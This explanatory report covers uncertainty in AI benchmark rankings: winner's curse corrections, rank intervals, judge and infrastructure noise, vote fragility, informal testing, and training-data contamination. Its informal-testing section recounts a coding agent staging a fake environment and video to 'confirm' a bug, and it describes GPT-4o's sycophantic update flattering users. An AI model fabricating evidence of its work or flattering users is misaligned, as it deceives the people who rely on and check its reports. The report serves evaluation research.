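In February 2026, two systems tied for first place among the 173 on SWE-bench Verified, each having resolved 396 of the 500 issues (79.2%). The 95% interval of 75.6% to 82.8% would fairly describe the uncertainty for a buyer who had chosen one of the two before seeing any results. Choosing a system because it came first calls for a different calculation, since lucky systems are more likely to rank first.

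### The winner's curse

A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the top score on a leaderboard is more likely to be too high, because good luck helps a system reach the top. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulated models to show that the winner of a benchmark tends to score above its true ability. On a 500-task test, one model had a 50.0% chance of passing each task and the other 50.5%. The winner scored 51.5% on average, but its true ability averaged only 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the models' true abilities were 10 points apart, the overstatement almost disappeared, because the better model won nearly every test regardless of luck.

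More competitors make the problem worse. Among ten equally able models with independent errors of 1.8 points, the winner's score would be about 2.8 points too high on average. The overestimate is usually smaller on real leaderboards, because all the systems attempt the same tasks and a lucky draw of easy ones raises all their scores.

To estimate the overstatement on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues imitate the selection with the published marks. For SWE-bench Verified the steps are:

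1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every system's mark on each task drawn.
2. Rank all the systems on this smaller test.
3. Take the winner's score on the smaller test and subtract the same system's score on all 500 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and rescale the average to a test of 500 tasks.

Luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the rescaling factor is √(268/500) = 0.73. In general, with m tasks drawn from N,

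adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the m tasks − its score on all N).

The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks, but then the gaps between the published scores, which are partly luck, would be about as large as the noise from redrawing the tasks. The published leader would win too many of the redrawn tests, and the estimated overstatement would be too small. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which gives systems of nearly equal ability nearly equal chances of winning.

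On SWE-bench Verified, the average difference in step 3 was about 1.5 points, which gives an adjustment of 1.12 points for first place and a smaller one for second. Because the two leaders tied, Xu and colleagues gave both the average of the two adjustments, 0.90 points. That lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or about four issues. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough, because each new entry beat a record that was probably inflated too.

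### Rank intervals and tiers

In the same redrawn tests, the two leading systems came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26.4% of the time. The middle 80% of each leader's ranks ran from first to sixth.

Xu and colleagues then group systems into tiers. They go down the leaderboard and add each system to the current tier as long as the rank intervals of all the tier's systems still have at least one rank in common. With 80% intervals, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 systems, any of which could plausibly rank sixth. The tier grows to 24 systems with 95% intervals.

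The size of the leading tier, 13 systems, depends on the method as well as the data. It shrank to four in a clustered version of the analysis, which let all the issues from one software project vary together. This may be partly because the clustered version uses all 500 tasks, while the main version ranks systems on 268 and so has more noise. Neither version finds a clear winner. In the clustered version, the third-placed system came first most often, 33.8% of the time.

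Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a different method that gives rank intervals a formal guarantee. They compare every pair of models, correct for the large number of comparisons, and count the models significantly better and significantly worse than each one. If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its rank interval is 3 to 6. In their simulations with some models exactly tied, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the counting method. This supports Xu and colleagues' decision to avoid the ordinary bootstrap, although the intervals they used instead have a guarantee only as the number of tasks grows very large.

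Rank intervals depend on what the analyst treats as the sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating every answer as a separate observation gave each model a definite rank, and treating the wordings as the sample made little difference. Treating the subjects as a sample of all those the test might have covered made the intervals overlap, so that three models could plausibly be fourth. These wider intervals are the relevant ones for a buyer who wants to use a model on a new subject. On virology alone, the 15 models were almost indistinguishable.

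### The same correction on 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks, using results published between August 2024 and April 2026. The adjustment to the top score ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. Twelve had more than one system in the leading tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted | Systems in leading tier |
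|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

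The largest adjustments are on tests with only 50 tasks. The overstatement comes from sampling, not from anyone having seen the questions, so adding tasks reduces it but keeping them secret doesn't.

To check the correction, the team split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. The winner's curse is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the whole. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error on a single leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes the bias but not the ordinary noise. The correction removed only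 4.6 of the 7.8 points of overstatement on the instruction-following test, and it took off too much on the airline test.

One of the two assumptions behind the method's proof is that the tasks are independent draws from a single population. SWE-bench doesn't satisfy this because its tasks come from 12 projects, but the adjustment for SWE-bench Verified stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 points when the researchers allowed for the projects in two different ways. The adjustment for the telecom test changed more, rising from 0.18 to 1.05 points when its tasks were grouped into their three subcategories, though three groups are too few for a reliable answer.

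The other assumption is that systems fall into tiers whose members have exactly the same true score, with clear gaps between tiers. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation. It does little harm at the top of a close leaderboard, where true differences are too small to detect. When the leader really is far ahead, the method overcorrects. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, it subtracted about 0.18 points when the true overstatement was under 0.01.

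### Errors that more questions don't reduce

All of this accounts only for the luck of which tasks are in the test. A score can also depend on the wording of the prompt, the model that grades the answers, and the run. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, combines these under the name "total evaluation error". The idea comes from survey research, which treats every stage of a poll as a source of error. Leaving out several smaller terms, Messing's formula for the variance of a score is

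item variance / N + prompt variance / V + judge variance / M + item–judge variance / (N × M) + rerun variance / (N × V × M × R),

where N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings, M the number of judges (the grading models) and R the number of runs. The item–judge term covers judges who disagree about particular answers, as opposed to a judge who is stricter about everything.

Only the terms divided by N shrink as the test gets longer. Suppose a model scores 80% and its average score varies across equally reasonable judges with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 500 items and one judge, the standard error is √(1.79² + 2²) = 2.7 points. With 50,000 items it is √(0.18² + 2²) = 2.0 points. The usual formula leaves out variation between judges, so it would give a margin of ±0.35 points for the longer test, when the real margin is ±3.9. Using four judges would cut the real margin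 to about ±2.0.

Messing's first case is AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judge models decide whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe. He used 141 replies from four chatbots, with three judges and five prompt wordings. Differences between judges, including their disagreements over particular items and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance, while rerunning the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three wordings each would halve the standard error but cost nine times as much as a single judge. Running every combination of judge and wording eight times would cost 120 times as much as a single judge and reduce the error by only another 5%. Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary, but judges remained the largest source of variance when Messing left out any one of them. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid for the work.

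Messing had language models judge 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches that visitors had already voted on. He took the average verdict across three judges and five wordings as the target, and tested how often an interval based on one judge and one wording contained it. With 100 matches, coverage was reasonably good. With 2,000 matches, intervals meant to have 95% coverage contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around a single judge's verdicts.

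On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. This fits Neuhof and Benjamini's finding that subjects matter more than wordings. The result depends on using sensible prompts. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off at the length limit. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

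The fourth case, a re-analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, bears most directly on rankings. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models differ according to the published intervals, but those intervals reflect only repeated runs. Messing re-analysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses and added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from how well each model suits each harness, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With these sources included, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlap. A buyer who will use the same harness as the leaderboard can ignore the harness uncertainty, but the choice of tasks still matters.

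### Noise from the computers that run the test

An agent that installs software and runs programs needs memory and processing time, and the tester decides how much it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's engineers couldn't reproduce the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. Their system stopped any task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, while the official system allowed brief overruns.

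The engineers then ran one Claude model in one harness at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, which explains only part of the gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, changes in the success rate were no larger than the noise, because most of the agents that had crashed would have answered wrongly anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was making tasks easier. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. With a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code, while an agent that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed.

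The effect on SWE-bench was smaller, with five times the memory raising scores by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. This kind of error can be partly corrected. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

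The choice of processor can change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests a server handles together), using models that always chose the most likely next token. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, varied by up to 9%, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The cause is again rounding, which can depend on which other users' requests share the batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The 9% is close to a worst case because AIME has so few problems that a handful of changed answers moves the score a lot.

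### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings from visitors' votes with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of A − rating of B)).

The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the order. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings exactly.

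Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to make the top two models change places. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a far weaker opponent, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote affects a rating in proportion to the gap between its actual result and the result the rating formula predicted.

| Source of results | Results removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
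| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost certainly change nothing. The two models were also successive preview versions of GPT-4, so a near-tie is unsurprising. The basketball figure suggests that the fragility comes mainly from closeness at the top, since careless voting can't affect NBA results. MT-bench held up best, which the researchers attribute to its 80 carefully written questions and expert voters. It also compared only six models, and a wider gap between the first two may explain part of the difference. Even tens of thousands of votes don't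 make first place secure when two models are almost equal.

### Which rankings hold up

These re-analyses most weaken claims about first place. On SWE-bench Verified, at least four systems could be the best, and beating the previous record by less than a point is weak evidence of progress. Adjacent systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard are similarly hard to rank. Larger differences in score are much better supported.

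Two of the 14 leaderboards in Xu and colleagues' study have a clear winner. The leader came first in 94% of the redrawn tests on the telecom benchmark and in 99% on the pooled LiveBench. Newer tests also show a mixture of clear and uncertain ranks. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks from records of agents at work, compared nine models on 107 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 led by 4.2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 6.6, and came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples. The other eight models formed two groups that differed significantly from each other, but models ranked next to each other within a group did not differ significantly.

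Individual test results can vary between runs while the average stays stable. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same system five times. Half of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others, yet the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79% of single tests gave the same verdict three times in a row. It also compared 25 entries in pairs, using only tasks that both could solve alone, and the entry ranked higher on the leaderboard still won 294 of the 300 comparisons.

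Large leads also take fewer repeated runs to detect. With the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, one run of each system is enough to detect a 10-point improvement, while a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Leads of a few points are also usually consistent with the models' scores on other benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, and the predictions correctly order 92% of pairs of models that are at least 5 points apart.

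The ranking of systems is often more reliable than their scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings of 19 agents had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a similar distinction for ImageNet, where error rates don't carry over to other collections of photographs, but models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on the others too. A claim that one system is well ahead of another can therefore remain true after a repair shows that the systems' original scores were wrong.

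Long trends are the most likely to remain after correction, because small gains add up. SWE-bench's team reported 65% with its minimal harness in July 2025, and by February 2026 the best score with that harness on its leaderboard was 76.8%. Xu and colleagues' correction would lower the later score to 75.7%, which still leaves a rise of more than 10 points in seven months. Changes to the harness may account for some of that rise, and no correction for sampling can rule out contamination or gaming.

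Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into a single index of 264 models released since 2023, so luck on any one test has little effect on the overall trend. A change in the speed of progress is harder to establish than progress itself. Epoch AI tested its method for detecting an acceleration on a simple case, in which the pace changes once and abruptly, but notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

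## Informal testing with a few prompts

A buyer who can't separate the top systems on a leaderboard can try them informally, which programmers call "vibe-testing". This can catch faults that large test suites miss, but it is a poor way to measure how often a fault occurs.

### What informal testers do

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, keeps dozens of favourite prompts. He asks image models for an otter on a plane, and he has asked language models for a paragraph about someone who is holding a newborn and has 47 words left to speak in their life. The writing prompt shows a model's style and whether it can count. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost track of the word count. Mollick's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, notes that the few robust benchmarks cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding. Someone who wants a model for writing or business advice has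 few scores to go on.

Other testers do a few days' work with a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and Nathan Lambert used both for programming, data analysis and routine chores. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), he writes that he "barely looked at the evaluation scores". He thought Codex was slightly better at finding bugs, but he found Opus easier to trust with a vague instruction to tidy up some code and submit it, because Codex might skip files or put things in strange places.

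Checking a single piece of work closely takes longer, but it can expose a fault that a summary hides. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. The agent named a plausible change, reported that a test confirmed it, and supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something about the video felt wrong to Luu, who repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the bug, which anyone grading the work from the video would have missed.

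In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, almost all with technical backgrounds, and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model. Among those who described their methods, 73% typically try tasks from their own work and 65% compare models side by side. Only 39% typically run the same prompt again, so most may never notice how much a model's answers vary. Half improvise their prompts each time, 10% have a consistent set, and 18% have a "golden prompt" that they give every new model.

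### An update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI has described a case in which informal testers noticed signs of a problem that its measurements missed. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each model before launch had warned that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and user response, launched the update, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

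More data would not have helped, because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The user trial tracked measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, on which a flattering model is likely to do well, and OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to the update's training. A larger trial would probably have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the flattery. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* criticises OpenAI for testing only "for particular things, not for worrisome things in general". Someone talking freely with the model isn't limited to a checklist, so they have some chance of noticing a fault that nobody has identified yet.

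None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The case is also famous because the hunch turned out to be right, so it doesn't show how often such hunches are false alarms. If the same experts feel uneasy about every other update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and admits that relying on qualitative judgement when the other signals look good "feels risky". OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such judgements even when the metrics are favourable.

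### Prompts that match the user's own work

Informal testers also have an advantage when their needs differ from those of the people who wrote the benchmark. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of those who answered the question had found a model significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. Respondents most often thought benchmarks missed how well a model fits their own way of working. Even so, half rated the match between their impressions and published results at 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and fewer than a quarter rated it below 4. Most of these users seem to regard benchmarks as imperfect but of some use. The survey recorded only perceived agreement, and its respondents were a small and unusually technical group.

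The same researchers tested whether a user's wording can change which model is judged better. They took 100 short Python exercises and had a language model rewrite each one as four imaginary users might phrase it, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Other language models then compared the models' answers on each user's behalf. If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won automatically.

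For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and 77% with the personal wording. It won only 6% with neutral paraphrases, so rewording alone didn't cause the reversal. GPT-5.1 tended to answer the bare exercises tersely, while GPT-OSS-20B explained everything, which is what a beginner wants. GPT-5.1 also gave explanations once the prompt mentioned a beginner.

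The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the percentages suggest. Human annotators agreed with the language-model judges on 89% of verdicts about the original prompts, but agreement on the personal prompts was too low to support a conclusion, so part of the reversal may reflect the judges' preferences.

### What ten prompts can prove

One failure disproves a claim that a model never fails, such as a vendor's promise that a legal assistant never invents court cases, but it does not show how common failures are. A model that fails one time in 20 has a 5% chance of failing on the only prompt a tester tries, so that one result is compatible with any failure rate from about 5% to 100%.

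A run of successes is less informative than it feels. Suppose that a model fails a fraction f of the prompts that a user might give it. The chance that it passes ten randomly chosen prompts in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that ten successes fail to rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

After ten successes out of ten, the model might still fail on about a quarter of prompts. Thirty successes in a row lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. An afternoon of informal testing therefore can't establish that a model is safe to leave unsupervised on work where a 1% failure rate would be too high.

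Comparing two models on a few prompts has a similar weakness. If a tester prefers model A on 8 prompts out of 10, the result is suggestive at best, because tossing a coin for each prompt would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. A 9–1 split is more convincing, because coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven only 2% of the time. But if A is better on 70% of the tester's prompts, it has only a 15% chance of winning at least 9 out of 10. With 50 prompts, 33 wins are enough to be convincing, and A has a 78% chance of getting them.

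Small samples work well when the difference being measured is large compared with the variation between repeats. Mollick asked several models ten times each to rate, from 1 to 10, a dubious plan to deliver guacamole by drone. Each model gave fairly consistent ratings, but the ratings varied widely between models. Ten repeats are plenty to show that the models disagree about that plan, but Mollick would need to test more business plans to find out which models would rate other plans more highly.

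### Striking cases and chosen prompts

These calculations assume that the tester chose the prompts beforehand and counted every result. Informal testers seldom do, and the results other people hear about are an even more selective sample. If 100 people each compare two equally good models on ten prompts, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them sees a 9–1 or 10–0 split, and that person has the most striking result to post. Viral failures are selected in the same way, but from many more attempts. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts and a million people try it once, about 100 of them will have a failure to share. A reader who sees one of their screenshots can't tell whether the model fails once in 10,000 attempts or once in ten.

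Testing a new version of a model only on prompts that the old version failed can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model fails every prompt 30% of the time at random, and a user saves its failures to test the next version. Even if the next version is no better, it will pass about 70% of the saved prompts, and the user will conclude that the developer has fixed most of the old faults. Running the old model again on the same prompts would reveal the mistake, because it would pass about 70% of them too.

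Knowing which model produced an answer can also affect the verdict. A tester who expects a model to be good may forgive a vague reply that would count against its rival, and may remember its successes. Lambert had used Anthropic's coding agent heavily before he compared it with OpenAI's, so his habits already suited Anthropic's. He also says he based much of his view that OpenAI's model is the better coder on other people's accounts. When reviewers read one another, ten favourable reviews may provide much less evidence than ten separate trials.

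### Pelicans on bicycles

The best-known informal test is Simon Willison's request to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a language model has to place the wheels, frame and beak without seeing the result. Willison started the test as a joke in October 2024, but for a long time the models that drew better pelicans were also generally more useful.

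That connection no longer held by 16 April 2026, when Willison reported in a blog post that a 21-gigabyte model on his own computer had drawn a better pelican than Anthropic's newest release, Claude Opus 4.7. He very much doubted that the smaller model was more useful. To check whether its developer, Alibaba, had trained it on his pelican prompt, he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle. The smaller model again drew the better picture, so it seemed to be good at such drawings in general.

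Informal prompts are hard to train for because a tester can easily vary them. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argued that a lab that trained for his test would get caught, since he would try other creatures on other vehicles and see the quality drop. Willison (2026) admitted that his spot checks of this kind had been far less careful than those of Dylan Castillo, a programmer who ran an experiment to test whether labs were training for the prompt.

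*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Seven models drew each prompt three times, producing 1,008 drawings for about $80, and another model rated the drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Since a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard, Castillo also estimated how much better each lab did on pelicans, on bicycles and on pelicans riding bicycles than the difficulty of the drawing would predict. One of the 21 estimates was statistically significant, a small advantage for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, but chance alone would produce about one significant result.

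The experiment showed little sign of training for the test, but it could not rule out a modest effect. The intervals averaged ±0.6 points on the 5-point scale, and training a model on drawings of all kinds would have raised its scores on every combination.

Castillo's data also show the danger of finding a pattern first and a theory afterwards. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous. But 81% of all the animals on bicycles faced right, as did 78% of all the pelicans, and three other combinations reached 19 or 20 out of 21. The unanimous result is therefore weaker evidence of a memorised picture than it would seem on its own.

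### From viral failures to a benchmark

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied the same approach to viral failures in general. They began with widely shared posts about leading models getting something simple wrong. They identified the skills involved, such as counting objects or following an arrow, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

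The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants that changed the names, order or layout but kept the task the same, and at least one model also had to get each variant wrong. Four people tried every original question without tools, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. After an audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, 136 families of four questions remained, for a total of 544.

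Eighteen models attempted every question six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each of the four questions in a family. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. The score for each question is the fraction of possible sets of four attempts, chosen from the six, that contain no failures. If a model fails one of its six attempts, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no failures, so it scores one third on that question. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

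Some drop was inevitable, because a model had to succeed 16 times instead of once. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would pass only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the families. The real scores are much higher because the failures are concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes passed.

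These results also show that a striking failure in a viral post is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill being tested. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually had trouble with only that one and answered the other three correctly every time. Such a failure may not distinguish the model from its competitors either. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a post could have shown the same failure in almost any of them.

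A language model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model put the share at 72%. Visual errors were bound to be common because 58% of the questions include an image, but more reasoning also did less to prevent them than to prevent other errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

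The scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team chose questions that had caused failures. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so their failures did not affect which questions the team wrote. However, the team used answers from some of the evaluated models to audit the questions and to choose which variant to drop from each family. The questions are also slightly harder than the benchmark's name suggests. On the original questions that made the final set, a single person was right 91% of the time, and the errors were usually slips rather than confusion. The models' mistakes are surprising because the models did worst on the visual questions, where people did best.

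### A test that a small team can run

A team can keep most of the benefits of informal testing and remove its worst biases by fixing the prompts, hiding the models' names and writing the scoring rules in advance. The firm from the first section, whose code is twenty years old and in a language that SWE-bench doesn't cover, could draw 50 bugs at random from those its programmers have already repaired. Bugs chosen from memory are likely to be the strange ones. The firm should keep the bugs and the repairs off the internet. Willison describes publishing a backup prompt as "burning" it, because a developer could then train on it.

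Before running either model, a programmer writes down what an acceptable repair of each bug must do and what would count against it. Both models then attempt every bug with the same tools and time limits. A colleague removes the models' names and shuffles the order of the repairs, and the programmer records a preference for each pair before learning which model produced which. Blinding makes favouritism harder, though it is imperfect because people who use these models every day often recognise their styles. Mollick recommends a similar procedure to companies and cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which expert graders didn't know whether a person or an AI had done the work. Grading for GDPval took more than an hour per task, so the programmer's time may cost the firm more than the models do.

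If one model wins at least 33 of the 50 comparisons, the firm has reasonable evidence that that model is better for this code. If the split is 28 to 22, the firm can choose on price. Running both models four times on each bug would show which is more dependable, which may matter more to the firm than average performance.

The programmers should still spend some time using the models freely, since a fixed set of prompts can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. When they notice something odd, they can write three or four variants of the prompt that caused it and run each several times on both models. This takes a few minutes and usually shows whether they have found a weakness in one model, a weakness in both or a single unlucky answer.

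## Tests for prior exposure to the questions

The 50 bugs from the firm's own records have an advantage over SWE-bench Verified because their repairs have never been on the internet, so neither model is likely to have seen them in training. SWE-bench's issues and repairs are all on GitHub, where AI developers collect code to train on. For example, the repair of `kernS` is now part of SymPy, and a model trained on a recent copy of the library might reproduce it without working it out.

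### How items reach the training data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly web pages and code. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of the work it should do. Benchmark items can get into the training data at either stage.

The simplest form of prior exposure is an exact copy of the test questions in the training data. Olmo 3 is one of the few language models whose developers publish the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*). The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model and has since corrected the mistake.

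A model can still be exposed to benchmark questions or answers after exact copies are deleted from its training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data, which is training data written by another model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds datasets built from a benchmark. A translation can also teach a model the answer, even though it shares few words with the original. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of older models that found contamination of up to 91.8% on popular multilingual benchmarks. With software, a model can see the answer without the question, because a project's later code contains the fix and its release notes describe it.

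### Searching the training text

Developers who want to remove benchmark items from training data usually search for shared text. OpenAI's filtering searched for runs of 13 words shared with a test item for GPT-3, and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. A long match is good evidence that the item was in the data, though not that it affected the score. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the item was absent, because the search can miss a reworded copy.

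One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such cases by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and having a language model check the closest matches. They counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

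Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They applied the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 to the duplicates, and no filter caught more than 6.5% of them. All the methods they tried, combined, caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

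The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds. Flattening a list is a textbook exercise, and a programmer who has practised it hasn't cheated on a test that includes it. When "duplicate" is defined so broadly, finding one for every item is as much a sign that MBPP consists of standard exercises as it is a sign of contamination. The CodeForces figure is more troubling, because contest problems are supposed to require some new thinking.

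Some developers now check for similar meaning as well as shared text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 new training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is feasible for 1,535 tasks, but it doesn't cover the underlying model's pretraining text. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data at all. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at 30 models in *Position*, a paper on what developers should disclose, and found that developers had released the training data for four of them and published overlap statistics for five more.

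### Asking a model what it remembers

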